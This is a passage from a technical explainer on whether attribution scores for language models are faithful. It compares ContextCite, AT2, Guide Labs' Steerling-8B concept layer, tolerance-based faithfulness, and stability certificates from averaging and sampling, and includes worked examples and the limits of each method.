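Here $a_{\ell h}(s_i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to source $s_i$, averaged over the tokens of the response. AT2 fits the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ so that the scores predict the effects of random deletions on a set of training examples. Explaining a new response then requires no deletions. In tests on documents and on the model's own reasoning, AT2 was about as accurate as methods that make many deletions per example, and several times more efficient. Keeping only the parts of the context that AT2 ranked highly improved answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents.

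AT2 needs less computation than ContextCite, but its guarantee is weaker. ContextCite measures the effect of deletions from the document at hand, while AT2 assumes that heads which were informative on the training examples will be informative on this document. This reliance on training examples matters in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), which uses attention to predict the effect of hiding image regions. The predictor takes 1,152 values per region for a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, and it learns only from examples that the model answered correctly. Someone debugging a wrong answer would be using it on a kind of case it wasn't trained on. Hiding a few regions and measuring the effect would show whether the predictions still hold.

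### Faithfulness with a tolerance

A paper that Guide Labs published in August 2026 makes the size of the error part of the definition. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness relative to a model, a family of interventions (such as masking any one word) and a tolerance $\xi$. There are two conditions:

- Agreement: the scores predict the effect of every intervention in the family to within $\xi$.
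- Validity: the model's training included the altered inputs or explicitly prepared the model for them.

For the logit $\ell_y$ of an output token $y$, agreement means

$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \le \xi$$

where $\Delta \ell_y$ is the change observed when the model runs with the intervention, and $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ is the change implied by the scores alone. If we apply the same condition to log-odds, the two scores of 2.5 in the founding-year example are exactly right for deleting both sentences, but need a tolerance of at least 2.5 for deleting one.

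Madsen and colleagues argue that gradient methods fail the first condition. A gradient predicts the effect of removing a word only if the model is close to linear between the input with the word and the input without it, and ordinary training does not encourage this. They also argue that perturbation methods fail the second condition, because replacing words with zero vectors or random tokens produces out-of-distribution inputs.

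This shows that ordinary training doesn't guarantee faithful scores, but the scores may still be faithful. Madsen and colleagues accept that such methods can succeed. Anyone can measure agreement for an existing method by making the changes and running the model.

The validity objection is weaker against deleting whole sentences, since what remains is usually ordinary text. But a deletion can be valid in Guide Labs' sense and still change more than the user intended. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the middle sentence leaves normal text but makes "He" refer to John instead of Charlie.

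### A model trained for its own explanations

Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, the diffusion model from Nguyen's completeness tests, to meet these conditions. The model was first trained to fill in masked tokens in huge numbers of texts. When Guide Labs later trained it to follow instructions, they masked users' messages as well as the answers, so that masked prompts would still resemble the training data. The mask token can thus serve as a baseline that the model has learned to treat as missing information.

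A familiar baseline changes what the scores mean, because a model trained to fill gaps also tends to fill in the masked word, such as "Faso" after "Burkina". The effect of masking a word therefore measures the information it adds beyond what the model can predict from context.

For input attribution, Steerling-8B uses Integrated Gradients with mask tokens as the baseline. Between the baseline and the input, the path passes through points that blend a word's embedding with the mask's. Training contains no such blends, so Madsen and colleagues' claim that the path runs through states the model was trained on is true only of its two ends.

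A valid baseline also doesn't ensure that the scores match the effects of masking. The published formula doesn't make clear whether the other tokens stay in place while one token moves along the path. If they do, the exact score equals the effect of masking that token, which two runs would measure directly. If all tokens move together, as in standard Integrated Gradients, the scores can mispredict the effect of masking a single token. In the toy product, each factor gets ½, but masking either one lowers the output by 1, so the tolerance can't be smaller than ½. None of the four interpretability metrics in the paper measures how well the input scores predict the effect of masking. In Nguyen's tests, the scores also did not fully add up to the total change.

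### The concept layer

Steerling-8B's second kind of attribution gives credit to concepts, which are topics or styles such as "sports" or "formal tone". Guide Labs used an automated pipeline to label its training text with more than 33,000 of them. Just before the model computes its logits, an extra layer splits the vector $h$ for each position into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

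The first part, $\hat{k}$, is a sum of labelled concepts, each a learned vector multiplied by how active the concept is. The second, $\hat{u}$, is a similar sum of concepts that the model found for itself and that have no labels. The third is whatever remains, $\varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$. Since logits are linear in $h$, each token's logit splits the same way:

$$\ell_y = \hat{k}^{\mathsf{T}} W_y + \hat{u}^{\mathsf{T}} W_y + \varepsilon^{\mathsf{T}} W_y$$

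$W_y$ is the row of the output matrix for token $y$.

This decomposition is exact for any choice of concepts. Even if every concept vector were replaced with random numbers, the remainder would change to compensate, and the three terms would still add up to the logit. Completeness here is therefore no evidence that the model uses sensible concepts.

The layer does give exact agreement for one family of interventions. If a concept contributes 2 to a logit, halving its activity lowers the logit by exactly 1, provided everything else in the layer stays fixed, including the remainder, which would cancel the edit if it were recomputed. This is a stronger guarantee than ContextCite can offer, but it covers only the logits at one position in one run, not what the model goes on to write. It also doesn't cover Guide Labs' method of steering the model towards a topic, which adds a concept's vector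 in earlier layers, so the company had to test the effect of steering by experiment.

| Claim | Result after instruction training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The three terms add up to the logit | Exact | Algebra |
| Editing a concept in this layer changes the logit as its score predicts | Exact | Algebra |
| Concepts, rather than the remainder, make up most of the contributions | 89% | Measurement |
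| The tokens a concept promotes fit its label | 3.8 out of 5 | Ratings by a language model |

The 89% is less impressive than it sounds because it includes the unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction a person can interpret. It is also a share of summed absolute values, so contributions that cancel each other still count in full. Suppose the labelled concepts contribute 10 to a logit, the unlabelled ones −9 and the remainder 2. The concepts then make up 19 of the 21 in total absolute value, or 90%, even though the remainder accounts for 2 of the logit's 3.

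### Is the label right?

An exact score can still mislead if its variable is poorly named. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also contains hidden information about gender. Its score correctly predicts the effect of editing the variable, but a reader who sees "sports" will misunderstand the reason for that effect. Their full definition of an inherently interpretable model therefore also requires that the scored variables be part of the computation, that their descriptions be accurate, and that they account for a stated share of the prediction.

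There is little evidence that the descriptions are accurate. A language model produced the ratings in the table by judging whether a concept's label, its description and the tokens it promotes most match. A variable that encodes both sports and gender could easily score well on this test. Guide Labs also studied whether the concept names make sense to people, but a name can make sense without fitting the variable.

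Another metric, the concept loss, measures how well the model detects which labelled concepts are present in a chunk of text. Its value of 0.002 is low partly because almost all of the 33,000 concepts are absent from any given chunk. The first stage of labelling produced 10 to 15 tags per chunk. If about 12 concepts are present on average, a detector that ignored the text and always guessed the average frequency would have a loss of about 0.003.

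Instruction training also made the labelled and unlabelled parts overlap more, and the measure of their dependence rose from 1.55 to 2.86 (lower is better). When two parts carry the same information, the share of credit the labelled part gets is somewhat arbitrary.

### What the design costs

Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2 and 67.3, with a mean of about 58. Madsen and colleagues describe the gap as roughly 10% and point out that the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 on six benchmarks, about a quarter below the mean of the five comparison models.

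These comparisons can't isolate how much performance is lost to interpretability, because the models differ in training data, among other things. Madsen and colleagues therefore also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, and concluded that the loss doesn't grow with scale. The layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in an 8-billion-parameter one, so the smallest models are at an unusual disadvantage. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the models with the layer appear to improve faster with size than they really do. It also weakens any extrapolation to much larger models.

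A small-scale test gives more direct evidence that relying only on the concepts reduces capability. Guide Labs tried removing the remainder, which forces every prediction through the concepts and raises their share to 100%. The model lost too much capability, so Guide Labs kept the remainder.

Guide Labs designed the model, chose the metrics and ran the tests, and Nguyen works there too. No outside group seems to have published an evaluation yet. A useful one would mask words in prompts, compare the resulting changes in output with the input scores, and report the tolerance that the scores meet.

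### Certifying that a prediction stays the same

A stability certificate concerns whether the predicted label changes, so the scores don't have to predict the size of an effect. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) turn an attribution into a set of selected features, such as the highest-scoring quarter of the words, and mask the rest before running the classifier. The selection is stable up to radius $r$ if revealing any $r$ or fewer of the masked features never changes the predicted label.

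Checking every possible addition would take too long, so they change the classifier. The new one averages the old one's outputs over many random maskings, each of which keeps a feature with probability $\lambda$. Revealing one more feature matters only in the maskings that keep it, and class scores lie between 0 and 1, so each score can change by at most $\lambda$. After $r$ additions, the leading label has lost at most $\lambda r$ and a rival has gained at most $\lambda r$. The label therefore can't change if

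$$r < \frac{\text{lead}}{2\lambda}$$

With a lead of 0.6 and $\lambda = 1/8$, the certificate covers any two additional features. It holds with certainty because a structured set of maskings gives the exact average rather than an estimate.

The certificate applies to the averaged classifier, which uses only about an eighth of the revealed features at a time. A smaller $\lambda$ certifies more additions but hides more of the input, which tends to lower accuracy. Even with the largest possible lead, $\lambda = 1/8$ certifies at most four additions.

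Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, avoid this trade-off by asking how often random additions leave the label unchanged. One can estimate that frequency for any classifier by sampling. To be within $\epsilon$ of the true frequency with probability $1 - \delta$, it is enough to take

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

samples. With $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.1, this comes to 150 runs, however many features there are.

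A high frequency can hide a rare but important exception. Suppose 20 words are still masked, and one of them is a "not" that reverses the label. If we reveal two of the 20 at random, the "not" is among them 10% of the time, so the selection is 90% stable. A certificate of the first kind would fail even at a radius of one, because revealing the "not" alone reverses the label.

Neither certificate shows that the selected words are the important ones. Selecting the whole input is perfectly stable because there is nothing left to add, so a certificate means little without the number of words selected.

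Both papers test classifiers of images and short texts, not models that write freely. The guarantee from averaging would be hard to transfer to generative models, because the model would have to write from an average over heavily masked prompts. The sampling guarantee transfers more easily because it needs only a yes-or-no outcome. For example, one could keep a few sentences of a document, restore others at random, have the model write a new summary each time, and count how often it still names Ana Ruiz as chief executive. The same formula applies even if the model samples its words, as long as each run is independent.

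### What each result lets a user conclude

| Result | What a user may conclude | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite scores that pass a held-out test | Most random deletions from this document change the response's log-odds as predicted, within the tested tolerance | Covers only the kind of deletion tested |
| AT2 scores | The same is likely if this prompt resembles the training examples | Needs new deletions to confirm it |
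| Steerling-8B's concept scores | This variable contributed exactly this much to the token's logit | The label may be wrong or incomplete |
| Certificate from averaging | No addition of up to $r$ features changes the label | Applies to the averaged classifier |
| Certificate from sampling | Random additions leave the label unchanged with about this frequency | Rare exceptions can remain |

For the false summary, ContextCite fits the engineer's question best. It points to sentences in the document, and it works on the model that wrote the summary as long as the engineer can compute the probability of a given text. Steerling-8B's concept scores exist only for text that Steerling-8B wrote. They might show that a topic such as company management contributed to the word "Ruiz", but not which sentence the model misread. After running ContextCite, the engineer could use a sampling certificate to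 test whether its highest-ranked sentences are enough to make the model repeat the error when the rest of the document varies.
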